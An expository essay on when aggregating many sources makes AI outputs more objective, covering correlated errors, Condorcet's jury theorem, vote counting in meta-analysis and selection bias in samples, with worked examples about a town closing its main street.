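# When Aggregating Many Viewpoints Makes an AI System More Objective

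## What aggregation can and cannot correct

Aggregation combines several answers, estimates or opinions into one output, using a stated rule or a model. Pollsters and forecasters have long done this by hand or by formula. AI systems now do it routinely, in at least three ways.

A search assistant combines information from several web pages. Google says that in its version, a model turns one question into several related queries. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might cover herbicides, chemical-free removal, and prevention. The search engine fetches pages for all of them, and the model writes a single response with links. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, the summaries at the top of its results carry information "backed up by top web results".

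A panel puts one question to several AI models, or to one model many times. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) mentions two common forms: self-consistency, a majority vote over repeated answers from a single model, and judge panels, in which several models grade the same work. Some products do not take a vote. Microsoft's Model Council sends a question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, so the user can choose "with higher confidence".

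Other systems write on behalf of people. A town council deciding whether to close its main street to cars might collect four hundred written opinions and have a language model turn them into one group statement meant to express what the residents can jointly accept.

All of these outputs sound impersonal, but whether they are objective depends on what we mean by the word and on what kinds of mistakes the sources made. Combining views is very good at removing mistakes that vary independently from source to source, but it can't remove mistakes that the sources share.

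### Three senses of "objective"

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known modern account of a viewpoint-free view. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), he treats objectivity as a method of understanding. We step back from our view of something and form a new conception that includes both the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new conception can correct or confirm. For example, if a room feels warm to one person and cold to another, a thermometer reading and some physiology explain both feelings. Repeating the method often enough leads towards what Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere*, calls a vantage point "nowhere in particular".

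Averaging is much weaker than stepping back. Stepping back explains why each observer saw what they saw, which can expose an illusion they all share. Averaging their reports would preserve that illusion. Nagel warned that stepping back sometimes seems to yield a result when it has not, and he borrowed the idea of a "false objectification" from Nietzsche. He also thought that minds call for different treatment from physical things. In his account, being objective about people means understanding all their perspectives, including one's own, while still treating them as perspectives.

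The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes standpoint theorists, among them Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding, who hold that all human knowledge comes from some position, and that underprivileged positions in particular bring knowledge that others miss. Their critics reply that nothing guarantees that a science built on standpoints will produce more reliable theories. Whichever side is right, an aggregate that removes an unusual report may discard the only informed one.

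Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, asked what people check before they call something objective and identified eight standards. Two concern dealings with the world: people can use a result reliably as a tool, or reach it by several independent routes. Three concern one person's reasoning: keeping wishes from replacing evidence, keeping values out altogether (which she thinks is a mistake), and taking a balanced position across a range of values. The last three concern groups: a procedure that gives the same output whoever runs it, simple agreement among observers, and agreement after argument. Douglas argues that meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another. Observers may agree because they share an illusion. A fixed procedure, whether a majority vote or an accounting rule, removes personal whim, but its designers build values into its thresholds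 and choice of inputs.

Not everyone likes so long a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports attempts to find a common core in trust or reliance, and also Ian Hacking's proposal to drop the word and ask instead whether somebody has controlled particular sources of error. For a person building an aggregator Hacking's advice seems right in spirit, and three narrower words will do most of the work:

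- *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth. It is what Douglas's independent routes are meant to secure.
- *Impartiality* is the absence of a tilt towards one party. It corresponds to her balanced position.
- *Coverage* is faithfulness to the range of views that people hold. It is closest to Nagel's demand that perspectives survive as perspectives.

A system can gain one of these and lose another. Suppose the traders on the main street predict that closing it will cut their takings by 20%, and the cycling campaign predicts a rise of 20%. A summary that predicts no change favours neither side, but it is badly wrong if takings then rise by 15%. A summary can also be accurate but fail on coverage, for example if it correctly states that 62% of the letters support closure but leaves out thirty letters from people who cannot walk far from a parked car. And a summary can be faithful to the letters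 but repeat, as fact, a false rumour about the buses that appears in a third of them.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) provides some measured evidence of the same split. It sorts conflicts between retrieved web pages by cause and scores whether a model responds in the way that suits each cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct answer in 74.2% of cases where some of the pages were outdated or false. When the pages expressed conflicting opinions, the right response was to lay out the disagreement without taking a side, which the model did in 36.2% of cases.

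### The error of an average

One can calculate exactly how averaging affects accuracy. Let n sources estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage change in the street's takings a year after closure. The error of source i is b + eᵢ, where b is a bias shared by all the sources and eᵢ averages out to zero over many such questions. The standard deviation of eᵢ, which is its typical size, is σ. The correlation between eᵢ for any two sources is ρ, which is 0 if these errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

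The error of the average is then b plus the average of the eᵢ. Square it and take the expected value. The cross term vanishes, because the eᵢ have mean zero, and what remains is b² plus the variance of the average. To get that variance, add up the covariances of all pairs of sources and divide by n². There are n pairings of a source with itself, each worth σ², and n(n−1) pairings of different sources, each worth ρσ²:

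variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n

and therefore

**expected squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n**

The first term, b², is the constant lean. If every source took its figures from the traders' association, their estimates would all be too pessimistic for this street and for the next one. The second term, ρσ², comes from errors that the sources share on one question but would not repeat in the same direction on another, such as when they all rely on the same misprinted survey. Only the third term contains n. It is the noise from errors peculiar to each source, which tend to cancel. The first two terms are indistinguishable on any single question, and both are shared bias, meaning error in the same direction across sources, which averaging cannot remove.

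If b = 3 and σ = 10 percentage points, one source has an expected squared error of 9 + 100 = 109. Averaging a hundred independent sources reduces this to 9 + 1 = 10, but with ρ = 0.4 it falls only to 9 + 40 + 0.6 = 49.6. The table shows a few other cases.

| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 19 | 55 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.6 | 99.1 |
| no limit | 9 | 49 | 99 |

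At ρ = 0.4, the first ten sources provide 54 of the 60 points of improvement that any number of sources could bring, so adding more can contribute at most 6 points.

The spread of the answers does not reveal the error they share. Shared error moves all the answers together, so their variance around their own average is only (1−ρ)σ², which is 60 in the example. An analyst who computes the usual standard error from that variance gets the square root of 60/100, or about 0.8 points, while the real error is typically about 7 points. A higher correlation makes the computed error smaller and the real error larger. At ρ = 0.9, the computed error is 0.3 points and the real error is nearly 10.

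Replacing the mean with the median or a trimmed mean does not correct an error shared by every answer, because all three shift by the same amount as the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) make this point in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* and then test averaging directly. They had 15 open-weight models answer 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, and scored the errors in powers of ten. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had been unbiased on each question. The thirty answers did not influence one another, and the leftover errors were uncorrelated once the researchers held the question fixed. For each question, a model's answers clustered around that model's own wrong estimate.

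In the same study, recalibrating a model on questions with known answers removed its overall lean, the b of the formula, but left the part that changes from question to question. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but did not change the shared error, a clear case of manufactured certainty. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and thirty samples from one model are about the least diverse panel possible, so I would not read 1.7% as typical of panels. Mixing five models of similar accuracy did somewhat better, with a reduction of 6.6% relative to single-model teams of the same models.

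A companion study by the same researchers, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), measured how often an estimate fell within one order of magnitude of the truth. A single answer did so on 31.6% of questions, and the average of thirty answers did so on 33.4%. At least one of the thirty answers was that close on 57.3% of questions, but averaging cannot identify which one.

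The formula assumes that all sources have the same lean. If they don't, b is the average of their leans, and sources that lean in opposite directions can offset each other. A better mix of sources can remove bias as well as noise only in this way, and only if the leans balance. In the main Fermi experiment, all 15 models had an estimated overall lean upwards, so averaging across them did not remove it.

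### The effective number of sources

The same algebra gives a handy way of saying how much a crowd is worth. The average of n correlated sources has variance σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent ones has variance σ²/m. Set the two equal and solve for m:

**effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)**

A hundred sources with ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 100/40.6, or about 2.5, independent sources. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a voting example in which, at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

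The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out this correction in the 1960s for clustered samples. Researchers learn less about a town from five interviews in one household than from one interview in each of five households, and the denominator of the formula, which Kish named the design effect, measures the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to information sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same expression for votes that are either right or wrong. The expression is exact when every pair of voters has the same correlation and approximate otherwise.

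The more strongly reports are correlated, the less evidence their agreement provides. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, computed an exact case in which one source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time, and all three agree. If the reports err independently, they carry the weight of three. At a correlation of 0.3 they carry the weight of 1.70 independent reports, at 0.6 the weight of 1.27, and at 1, where they are copies, the weight of one. Counting every report in full therefore overstates the evidence from partly correlated reports, while counting their source only once understates it.

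The effective number is easy to over-interpret because it leaves out b. Fifty independent sources that all lean 3 points too high will produce an average about 3 points too high. A low effective number is also not a defect in itself, because the harm comes from the product ρσ². If b is zero, ten excellent sources that nearly duplicate one another (σ = 3, ρ = 0.9) have an expected squared error of about 8.2, while ten mediocre independent ones (σ = 10, ρ = 0) have an expected squared error of 10. Diversity is useful, but giving up too much accuracy to get it can increase the error. Computing the effective number also requires knowing ρ, which for AI models means checking their errors against known answers.

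### Sorting the question

All of this assumes that the question has a true answer. So the first step in building or judging an aggregator, before choosing any sources, is to decide what kind of question it has to answer. One useful test is to ask what observation would settle the question for people who now disagree. If that observation is already available, it is a question of settled fact. If the observation will only become available later, the question is a forecast. If no observation would settle it, because the answer depends on what people care about, it is a contested value question.

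A model can do some of this sorting itself. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that has a model assign a set of search results to one of five classes: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. The last two apply only where the question has "a verifiable factual answer". The scheme is useful, but I think it should separate conflicting opinions from conflicting research outcomes. An answer may describe a disagreement over values and a set of contradictory studies in similar ways, but the studies are estimates of something, and pooling them can give a more accurate estimate. An open research question therefore belongs with the forecasts when aggregating.

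Classifying the conflict before answering does seem to help. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, this step raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 73.3%, and supplying the correct class raised it to 87.9%. On outdated and false pages, the score rose only from 74.2% to 75.8% when the model classified the conflict, and to 80.3% when it was given the correct class. Without this step, the model apparently answers most questions as if they had one right answer, so classification helps mainly with value questions.

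Accuracy is the right standard for a settled fact, such as how many cars use the main street on a weekday. Balance between a correct count and an incorrect one has no merit, and coverage of different views matters only if the reader also wants to know what people believe.

A forecast of next year's revenue should be accurate too, but nobody can check it when it is made. Its users can ask instead for a probability and a record of how earlier probabilities compared with what happened. They can also reasonably ask that the forecast be impartial in the limited sense that nobody with a stake in the number has skewed it.

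Whether a quieter street is worth a longer journey for people who cannot walk far is a contested value question. For such questions, b, σ and ρ do not refer to anything, and the jury theorem, the classical argument that a large enough majority of competent judges is almost surely right, does not apply. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their own version of the theorem to questions with a ground truth. Accepting this does not require scepticism about morality, and Nagel was defending the objectivity of ethics in those same lectures. Even if there is a right answer, the parties have no agreed way of checking an aggregate against it.

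We can still ask for impartiality and coverage. Coverage is partly a factual matter, since anyone can compare the group statement with the four hundred letters. Whether the letters reflect the town is also a factual question, and Kish's correction applies to it, so the council learns less from four hundred opinions gathered at a handful of meetings than from four hundred residents picked at random. Impartiality is harder because somebody has to decide which positions to treat impartially, and no averaging rule makes that decision. Douglas recommends the balanced position for legitimate disputes, such as local jobs against environmental health, and rejects it where one end of the range consists of racist or sexist values.

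Most questions people bring to such systems combine several kinds of question. "Should the council close the street?" involves a traffic count, a forecast of takings and a judgement about whose convenience matters more. It is sensible to separate these parts and treat each according to its kind, although recombining them raises its own difficulties. A single tally of yes and no votes doesn't show where people disagree. A shopkeeper who expects the closure to cost her a fifth of her trade and a neighbour who expects the shop to gain from it may vote on opposite sides even though they agree about what matters.

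## When a majority is more reliable than its members

Some questions of fact have only two possible answers, such as whether the main street carries more than 8,000 cars on a weekday. A system that puts such a question to eleven models will usually count their votes. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters. His theorem is still the standard argument for polling a panel, and most of the ways a panel can go wrong involve breaking one of the theorem's conditions.

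### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose that n voters face a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with the same probability p, which is their competence, and their votes are independent. Let n be odd, so that ties cannot happen. The chance that exactly k voters are right is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so its accuracy is the sum of those terms:

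**P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n+1)/2 to n**

For three voters with competence 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648.

| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
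| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.156 |

Condorcet's theorem covers the first row. If competence is above one half, majority accuracy rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If competence is below one half, accuracy falls with every added pair and approaches 0, so a panel of one is the most accurate.

Adding two voters to a panel shows why. They can change the result only if the existing votes are split by a single vote. If the right answer trails by one, two correct newcomers make it win, and if it leads by one, two mistaken newcomers make it lose. The right answer is less likely to trail by one than to lead by one, in the ratio (1−p) to p, but two correct newcomers are more likely than two mistaken ones, in the ratio p² to (1−p)². Multiplying the two ratios gives the odds that a changed result is a correction rather than a new error. These odds are p to (1−p), or 3 to 2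 at a competence of 0.6. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes approaches p by the law of large numbers, so if p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

A majority's accuracy can rise slowly as voters are added. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority vote of 101 people is right about 58% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 people to reach 98%.

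### Unequal voters and more than two answers

Real panels mix strong and weak members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports that the majority of a very large group is still almost surely right if the voters' average competence stays clearly above one half. However, accuracy no longer rises steadily as the group grows. If two models that are each right 60% of the time join one that is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The weaker models overrule the strong one whenever they agree against it, and when they do, they are usually wrong. The majority beats the strong model alone only if the added models are each right more than 75% of the time. At 80%, the majority is right 93% of the time.

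A builder who ranks the available models and adds them from best to worst will therefore often reach a point where the next model makes the majority less accurate. Drawing larger panels at random from a fixed pool avoids this, because the average quality of the members no longer falls as the panel grows, but it gives up the option of using only the best models. If the competences are known and the votes are independent, a weighted vote is more accurate than either method. Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best weight for each voter is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's probability of being correct. With these weights, one voter at 0.9 outweighs five voters at 0.6, but not six.

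Many questions have more than two possible answers, and on these a group can be reliable even when each voter is right well under half the time. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that if voters are independent and equally competent, the option with the most votes is almost surely right in a large enough group, provided each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. For example, if 30% of a thousand voters pick the right answer out of five and the rest split evenly among the other four, the right answer gets about 300 votes and each wrong one about 175, give or take a dozen or so. But if one wrong answer is a popular misconception that attracts 35% of voters, a large group will almost surely choose it.

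The wording of a question also affects competence. The encyclopedia entry describes a climate panel asked whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if they will, most competent members answer no, because the evidence fits many nearby figures equally well. A yes-or-no vote is therefore a poor way to discover that a very specific claim is true.

When a system splits a question into parts, as the previous section recommended, it still has to combine the answers. Suppose closing the street is workable only if the ring road can take the traffic and the buses can turn at the station, and both are true. Each voter judges each part correctly 70% of the time, independently. Only 49% of voters then accept both parts, so a large group voting on "is it workable?" will almost surely give the wrong answer. If the same group votes on each part separately and the system combines the results,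 it will almost surely be right. Voting directly on the conclusion can be more reliable when voters know more about it than about the parts, for example because they have seen closures succeed in similar towns.

### Correlated votes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. Ladha (1992) showed that the theorem's conclusion still holds for correlated votes if the average correlation between pairs of votes is low enough. How low it must be is easiest to see in a model where each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π².

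As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches 1 only if π, the probability that a voter copies the leader, is below Δ/(1+Δ), where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of a right and a wrong vote. At a competence of 0.6 the gap is 0.2, so π must stay below one sixth and the correlation between votes below 0.028. If voters copy the leader one time in five, the correlation is 0.04, which most people would call negligible. Each voter is then right with probability 0.68 when the leader is right, but only 0.48 when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a large group will probably be wrong whenever the leader is. Even with many more voters, the majority is right only about as often as the leader, 60% of the time.

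The effective number of sources from the previous section doesn't reflect this. At a correlation of 0.04, it rises towards 25 as sources are added, and a majority of 25 independent voters with competence 0.6 would be right 85% of the time. The effective number measures how steady the vote share is, but whether the majority is right depends on whether that share is above or below one half, and a small correlation can be enough to change that.

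### Misleading questions

Voters can make the same mistakes even without a leader to follow. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out in their encyclopedia entry that voters who never communicate can still depend on one another statistically, because the same causes act on them. They may have read the same evidence, learned the same method, or sat in the same overheated room. If four hundred residents each study the same leaflet at home and vote in secret, a misprinted traffic count in the leaflet will make their errors coincide, even though none of them influenced another.

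The natural repair is to hold the shared causes, here the question and the leaflet, fixed. Whatever still varies between residents is then peculiar to each of them, so their votes are independent again. But the argument now depends on how competent residents are on this question, with this leaflet. A resident who is right about most local matters may be right only 30% of the time when working from a misprint. Condorcet's argument needs both independence and competence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a tension between the two. As we hold more of the shared circumstances fixed, independence becomes more plausible, but it becomes less plausible that voters are better than chance in every case.

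What survives is a weaker result. On each question, the share of correct votes in a very large group settles at the competence for that question, so the majority is right if that competence is above one half and wrong if it is below. Over many questions,

**accuracy of a very large majority = share of questions with competence above ½ + half the share with competence exactly ½**

This formula does not include the members' average competence. Suppose members are right with probability 0.7 on 80% of questions and 0.4 on the other 20%. They average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%, and the majority of a large group is right on 80% of questions. Now suppose they are right with probability 0.9 on 40% of questions and 0.45 on the other 60%. They average 63%, but the majority is right on only 40% of questions, because it is almost certain to be wrong on those where each member is slightly more likely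 to be wrong than right.

The table adds a third mix and shows how each changes as the group grows. The correlation ρ is the variance of competence across questions divided by m(1−m), where m is the average competence.

| Competence by question | Average member | ρ | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on 80%, 0.4 on 20% | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.80 |
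| 0.9 on 40%, 0.45 on 60% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.644 | 0.620 | 0.494 | 0.40 |
| 0.88 on 20%, 0.58 on 80% | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.687 | 0.766 | 0.958 | 1.00 |

The panels in the top and bottom rows have the same average competence and the same correlation, but as the number of voters grows, one majority's error rate approaches one fifth and the other's approaches zero. A builder who has measured only average competence and correlation can't tell which panel they have. Testing three voters doesn't help much, because the two majorities' accuracy then differs by only about one percentage point.

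Adding voters no longer always improves accuracy. In the top row, accuracy peaks at 0.818 with 31 voters and then falls towards 0.80, because larger panels stop getting the misleading questions right by chance. In the middle row, accuracy peaks with three voters, and a panel of nine is already less accurate than its average member.

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the claim that larger groups are more reliable is sound, but that the infallibility of huge groups is "an artifact of unjustified premises". Their theorem supports the first claim under a condition they call a tendency to competence, which the top two rows of the table don't meet. The condition requires a competence of 0.6 to be at least as common across questions as 0.4, 0.7 to be at least as common as 0.3, and so on for every pair equally far from 0.5.

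The condition seems reasonable for a broad range of everyday questions. It is much more doubtful for questions that someone sends to a panel because a single model had trouble with them, since this selects for questions that tend to mislead models.

Gathering new evidence can help where adding voters can't, because a new member who runs a separate experiment gives the group more information, while another reader of the same leaflet adds only another interpretation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that separate tests can share a hidden cause. If ten doctors each test the same patient for a virus, something in the patient's physiology may spoil all ten tests.

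Discussion may also help by raising competence on the misleading questions themselves. One resident who has seen the original traffic count can correct everyone who relied on the leaflet. According to the entry, discussion usually improves judgement, but this requires somebody in the group to have something to contribute. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's debates, the copies of a single model apparently had nothing to contribute, since they came to agree but kept their shared error.

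### Counting studies for and against a claim

A research assistant that reports "seven papers support this and three do not" is taking a vote among studies. Statisticians call this vote counting, and it was popular in literature reviews long before AI. Becker's *Multivariate Meta-Analysis* (2007) describes the usual version, in which the reviewer sorts studies into those with a statistically significant result for the hypothesis, those with a significant result against it, and those with neither, then adopts the conclusion of the largest group. Hedges and Olkin analysed this procedure in 1980 and found that more evidence can lead to worse decisions.

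Condorcet's arithmetic explains their result. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. When an effect is real, a study's competence as a voter is its power, the probability that it gets a significant result. Small studies often have a power below one half. At a power of 0.4, the chance that most studies get significant results is 35% with three studies, 25% with eleven and 2% with a hundred and one. Song and Tseng (2014) state the general result in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*. When single studies have less power than the required share of votes, the probability that a vote count detects a real effect falls to zero as studies accumulate.

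When there is no effect, the same studies are very reliable, because each correctly gives a non-significant result about 95% of the time. But when there is a true effect of modest size, each study is more likely to miss it than to detect it. The count therefore drifts towards "no effect" in both cases, and looks more authoritative with every study added.

The problem comes from reducing each study to "significant" or "not significant", which discards information, rather than from the studies themselves. Pooling the estimates of three equally precise studies, each with a power of 0.4, gives a significant result about 84% of the time. With eleven studies, a significant result is practically certain.

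McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that many reviewers of medical trials follow. In their example, two studies have identical estimated effects, but only the larger study's result is significant, so the count records one success and one failure.

The count can also err in the other direction. The textbook section *Why vote-counting is bad* describes a hypothetical case in which two small studies, with 50 participants in total, find significant effects, and a third, with 550 participants, finds almost nothing. Counting each study as one vote gives a two-to-one majority for the effect.

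McKenzie and Brennan accept counting each study as showing benefit or harm by the direction of its result alone, whether or not the result is significant. This is a large improvement, because a study with a power of 0.4 gets the direction of a real effect right about 96% of the time, and a majority of three such studies is right more than 99% of the time. However, if there is no effect, the directions split like coin tosses, and at least seven out of ten studies will favour the treatment 17% of the time. The count therefore needs a test against chance, and even then it doesn't show how large the effect is and gives a study of 50 people the same weight as one of 550. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, advise using vote counts alone only when no study contains enough information to compute an effect size.

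Song and Tseng offer an intermediate method for cases where only p-values are available. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect.) They fix the number of studies and find the smallest threshold that at least that many pass, rather than fixing the threshold and counting the studies that pass it. Suppose that five studies report p-values of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.9. None of them passes a 5% threshold. But if there were no effect in any of the studies, at least four of the five would have p-values of 0.15 or lower only 0.2% of the time.

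In simulated data, about 500 genes were truly active in at least six of ten studies. Vote counting detected 234 genes, almost all of them correctly. The new method detected 620, including most of the 500, but about 18% of its detections were active in fewer than six studies. Which method is preferable depends on how much harm a false lead would do. The new method has a clear advantage as studies accumulate, because its power rises towards 1 while the power of vote counting falls to zero.

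An AI research tool should therefore extract each paper's estimate, its uncertainty and the sample size, and pool them. If it can extract only the direction of each effect, it should say so. Its wording also needs checking, because language models readily produce phrases such as "most studies found". McKenzie and Brennan point out that such phrases are informal vote counts, usually with no stated rule for what counts as a finding. None of these methods corrects for unpublished studies, whose absence gives the remaining studies a shared bias.

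### Letting unsure voters abstain

Letting weak voters abstain can keep them from making a majority less reliable. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for this case. Each agent has a fixed competence that it does not know. It answers practice questions, learns after each whether it was right, and updates an estimate of its competence. It then votes on the final question only if the probability that its competence exceeds one half, given its record, is above a set threshold. The majority's accuracy approaches 1 as agents are added, provided that their average competence is above one half by a fixed margin and that the threshold leaves every competent agent a reasonable chance of voting.

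Karge simulated panels in which half the agents had a competence of 0.35 and half 0.75. Each agent first answered 19 practice questions. With the threshold at 0.5 and no prior opinion about its own ability, an agent votes if it got at least 10 right. About 99% of the strong agents and 9% of the weak ones qualify, which raises the average competence of those voting from 0.55 to about 0.72. In a panel of fifty, this raises majority accuracy from roughly 73% to 99%. Filtering helped even when the agents initially misjudged their own ability.

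The theorem guarantees much lower accuracy, only about 17% for the same panel of fifty, because Karge's formula allows for the worst case. It is also easy to set the threshold too high. At 0.99, an agent needs 15 correct answers out of 19, and more than half of the strong agents fail. In Karge's simulations, performance fell once the threshold was too strict for the better half of the agents.

This kind of abstention removes weak agents but doesn't protect against misleading questions. The theorem still assumes that agents err independently, and an agent's record reflects its overall competence across all questions. An agent that is right 75% of the time will confidently vote on the question with the misprinted leaflet, and so will every other agent that passed the test. Abstention would help there only if agents noticed that this particular question was doubtful, which people and models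 find hardest when the evidence is clear but wrong.

### Checks before trusting a vote

Builders can test most of this if they have questions with known answers. Two hundred questions like those the system will face are enough for a useful first test, although a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. All the checks below use a single table that records every member's answer to every question.

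The majority should first be compared with its best single member, since beating the average member is easy. The best member should be chosen on half of the questions and compared with the majority on the other half, otherwise luck will inflate its score. Only the questions on which the two disagree affect the comparison. If the majority is right on 18 of these and the single member on 6, a split at least this lopsided in the majority's favour would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

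Next, the builder can draw random panels of 3, 5, 7 and more members from the recorded answers and plot majority accuracy against panel size. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, that is a reason to add members of similar quality. If it has flattened or started to fall, misleading questions are a likely cause, and a smaller panel is the better choice.

A panel's average accuracy can hide questions that most members get wrong. Calculating the share of members that were right on each question reveals them. If the shares cluster around 0.6 or 0.7, the panel is close to Condorcet's case, and if they pile up near 0 and 1, it is not. With few members, each share is noisy. If eleven independent voters each have a 0.45 chance of being right on a question, the majority is still correct 37% of the time. Sampling each model repeatedly gives a steadier figure for that model. The questions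 that most members got wrong often have something in common, such as a recent change in the facts or a widely copied error, and the system can route that kind of question to a fresh source or a person.

Developers should measure accuracy separately for questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no. A panel that leans towards "no" will score very well on a test set where 90% of the answers are no, but it can get nearly all the other questions wrong, as a count of significant studies does. If the system weights votes or lets members abstain, developers should set the weights and the threshold on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another.

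The test questions also need to be about as difficult as the real ones. Questions with known answers tend to be settled and widely published, and shared sources are most likely to be right about those. The test gives a fairer estimate of how often the panel will meet a misleading question if it includes some questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ends, and some that users sent in because they doubted a first answer.

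## Choosing whose views go in

The town council has four hundred letters about closing the main street, and 62% of them support it. Suppose the town has 20,000 residents and is evenly divided. Then about 2.5% of supporters wrote in, but only about 1.5% of opponents. If the council appeals for more letters and receives eight hundred in total, without changing who tends to write, 62% will still be in favour and the error will still be 12 percentage points. This error is the shared lean, b, in the averaging formula.

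### What a tilted sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how selection produces such an error. Let f be the share of the population in the sample. Across the whole population, let σ be the standard deviation of the answers and r the correlation between being in the sample (1 for people in it, 0 for everyone else) and the answer. Meng calls this correlation ρ, but r avoids confusion with the error correlation between sources.

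The sample average differs from the population average by the covariance between inclusion and answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of inclusion is √(f(1−f)). Therefore

**error of the sample average = r × √((1−f)/f) × σ**

A random sample of m people from a large population has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting the two squared errors equal and solving for m gives the number of random respondents that the tilted sample is worth:

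**effective sample size ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/r²**

For the four hundred letters, f is 0.02 and r is 0.0343, so they are equivalent to about 17 residents picked at random. With eight hundred letters, f doubles but r rises to 0.049, so the effective size is still about 17.

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated that r was about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, answered a poll with that r, its effective size would be 0.01/0.99 × 1/0.005², or about 400. This r corresponds to a tiny difference in response rates: in an evenly divided electorate, 0.95% of Trump's supporters would answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The poll would then put him at 47.5%, with a computed margin of error of 0.06 points.

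Random selection keeps r close to 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For 231 million eligible voters, that is about 0.00007. A self-selected sample is extremely unlikely to have an r that small. Estimating r requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result, because the sample contains only people who answered.

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues compared two huge surveys with official figures for first Covid vaccine doses among US adults. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, by the Census Bureau, about 75,000. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overstated uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 14, though both had tiny margins of error. A random sample of eight or nine people would typically come as close as the Facebook survey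 did.

A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepts that a large sample doesn't correct bias but disputes how informative r is. r captures only selection errors, not errors from people misreporting or misunderstanding a question. It also doesn't show whether a survey is good enough for tracking change, since a survey that is 17 points too high every week would still show uptake rising.

### When reweighting works

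A badly skewed sample can sometimes be corrected. Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* describes how Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Andrew Gelman and a colleague forecast the 2012 US presidential election from a poll on the Xbox gaming platform. The poll drew over 750,000 responses in 45 days, only 7% of them from women.

The researchers divided the electorate into many small demographic groups and estimated support within each, using a statistical model that draws on data from similar groups when a group has few respondents. They then averaged the groups in proportion to their share of the electorate. For example, if 60% of the women and 45% of the men in such a poll support a candidate, the raw figure is 46% because most respondents are men, and weighting women and men equally raises it to 52.5%. The corrected Xbox estimates were in line with those of leading analysts, who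 used hundreds of conventional polls.

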